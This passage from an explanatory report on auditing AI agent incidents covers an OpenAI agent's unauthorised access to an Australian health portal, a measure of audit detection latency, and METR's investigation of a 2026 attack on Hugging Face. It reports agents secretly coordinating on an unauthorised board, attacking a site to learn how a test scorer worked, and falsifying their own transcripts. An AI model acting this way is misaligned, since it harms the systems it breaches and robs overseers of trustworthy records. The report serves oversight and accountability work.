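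Services Australia controlled the server and knew what the files were, but it had not detected the access. Its staff took until 15 September to confirm the weakness described in the email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, and that an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

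OpenAI offered to supply supporting evidence. If the agency still had the server's own logs from that morning, investigators could check the transcript against them.

### Audit detection latency

The Medicare case also shows that having evidence and acting on it can be weeks apart. Nian and colleagues define audit detection latency (ADL) for a broken rule as

ADL = *t*(determinable) − *t*(violation)

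Here *t*(violation) is the time of the first action that broke the rule, and *t*(determinable) is the earliest time somebody could have established the violation from the record. Suppose an agent sends an unapproved email at 10:00, but the auditor's record doesn't include the mail gateway's log until midnight. If the auditor needs that log to detect the violation, the ADL is 14 hours, even if nobody reads the log for a year.

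The time until somebody makes the finding therefore needs a separate measure. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's records must have been enough to establish the breach by 12 August, so the ADL was at most 54 days. If the software saved a full transcript while the agent worked, the ADL may have been only minutes, and nearly all of the 54 days would then be the time it took someone to find the evidence among billions of runs. ADL also depends on whose record is used. Services Australia's record may not have been enough to establish the breach at any point before OpenAI's email.

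| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | At most 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to somebody at the agency reading it | About 36 hours |
| From reading it to confirming the weakness | 4 days |

Different people would have to shorten each stage. Better search tools might have shortened the first, but the second depended on OpenAI's procedures, and a better record would not have shortened it.

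Another weakness of ADL as a performance measure is that it is undefined for violations nobody detects. A company that quickly detects small violations but misses serious ones could report an excellent average.

Legal deadlines often start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. Brömme notes that the EU AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident to report it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, requires manufacturers to notify the authorities of some security problems within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Such rules limit the delay between finding a problem and reporting it, but they put less pressure on a company to look for problems. They also create a reason to dispute the date of awareness. Brömme suggests checking records periodically and protecting the dated results of each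 check in the same way as the logs, which would help to show when a finding first became available to an organisation.

### What outsiders could establish about Hugging Face

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had far more evidence than the Medicare case, but nearly all of it came from one company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their two main sources were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

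These showed that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. The evidence also partly showed who had directed whom. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point worked on assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

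The transcripts were not fully reliable. Agents had researched how to falsify them because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them to check how each agent had reached its answer. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small, that made the agent appear to have run one command when it had run another. Signing the files in August could not have corrected this, because the false entries were there from the start. The 7% figure might also miss falsifications that left no visible inconsistency.

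METR lists several other limits:

- The data did not include a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack.
- The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable.
- Many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and the researchers could not find out why.
- Earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the agreed scope.
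- The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where the report says so, these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The initial plan was for two days on site, but when the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts. OpenAI was cooperative, but the researchers still depended on the company under investigation to fill the gaps. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledges that it made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

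Most of the evidence available to the independent investigators was not itself independent. Hugging Face's own server logs could have been used to check the transcripts, but METR does not list them among its main sources. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI's terms. The commenter called for investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US agency for transport accidents has, and for the law to require it if companies refuse.

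According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for deeper investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.
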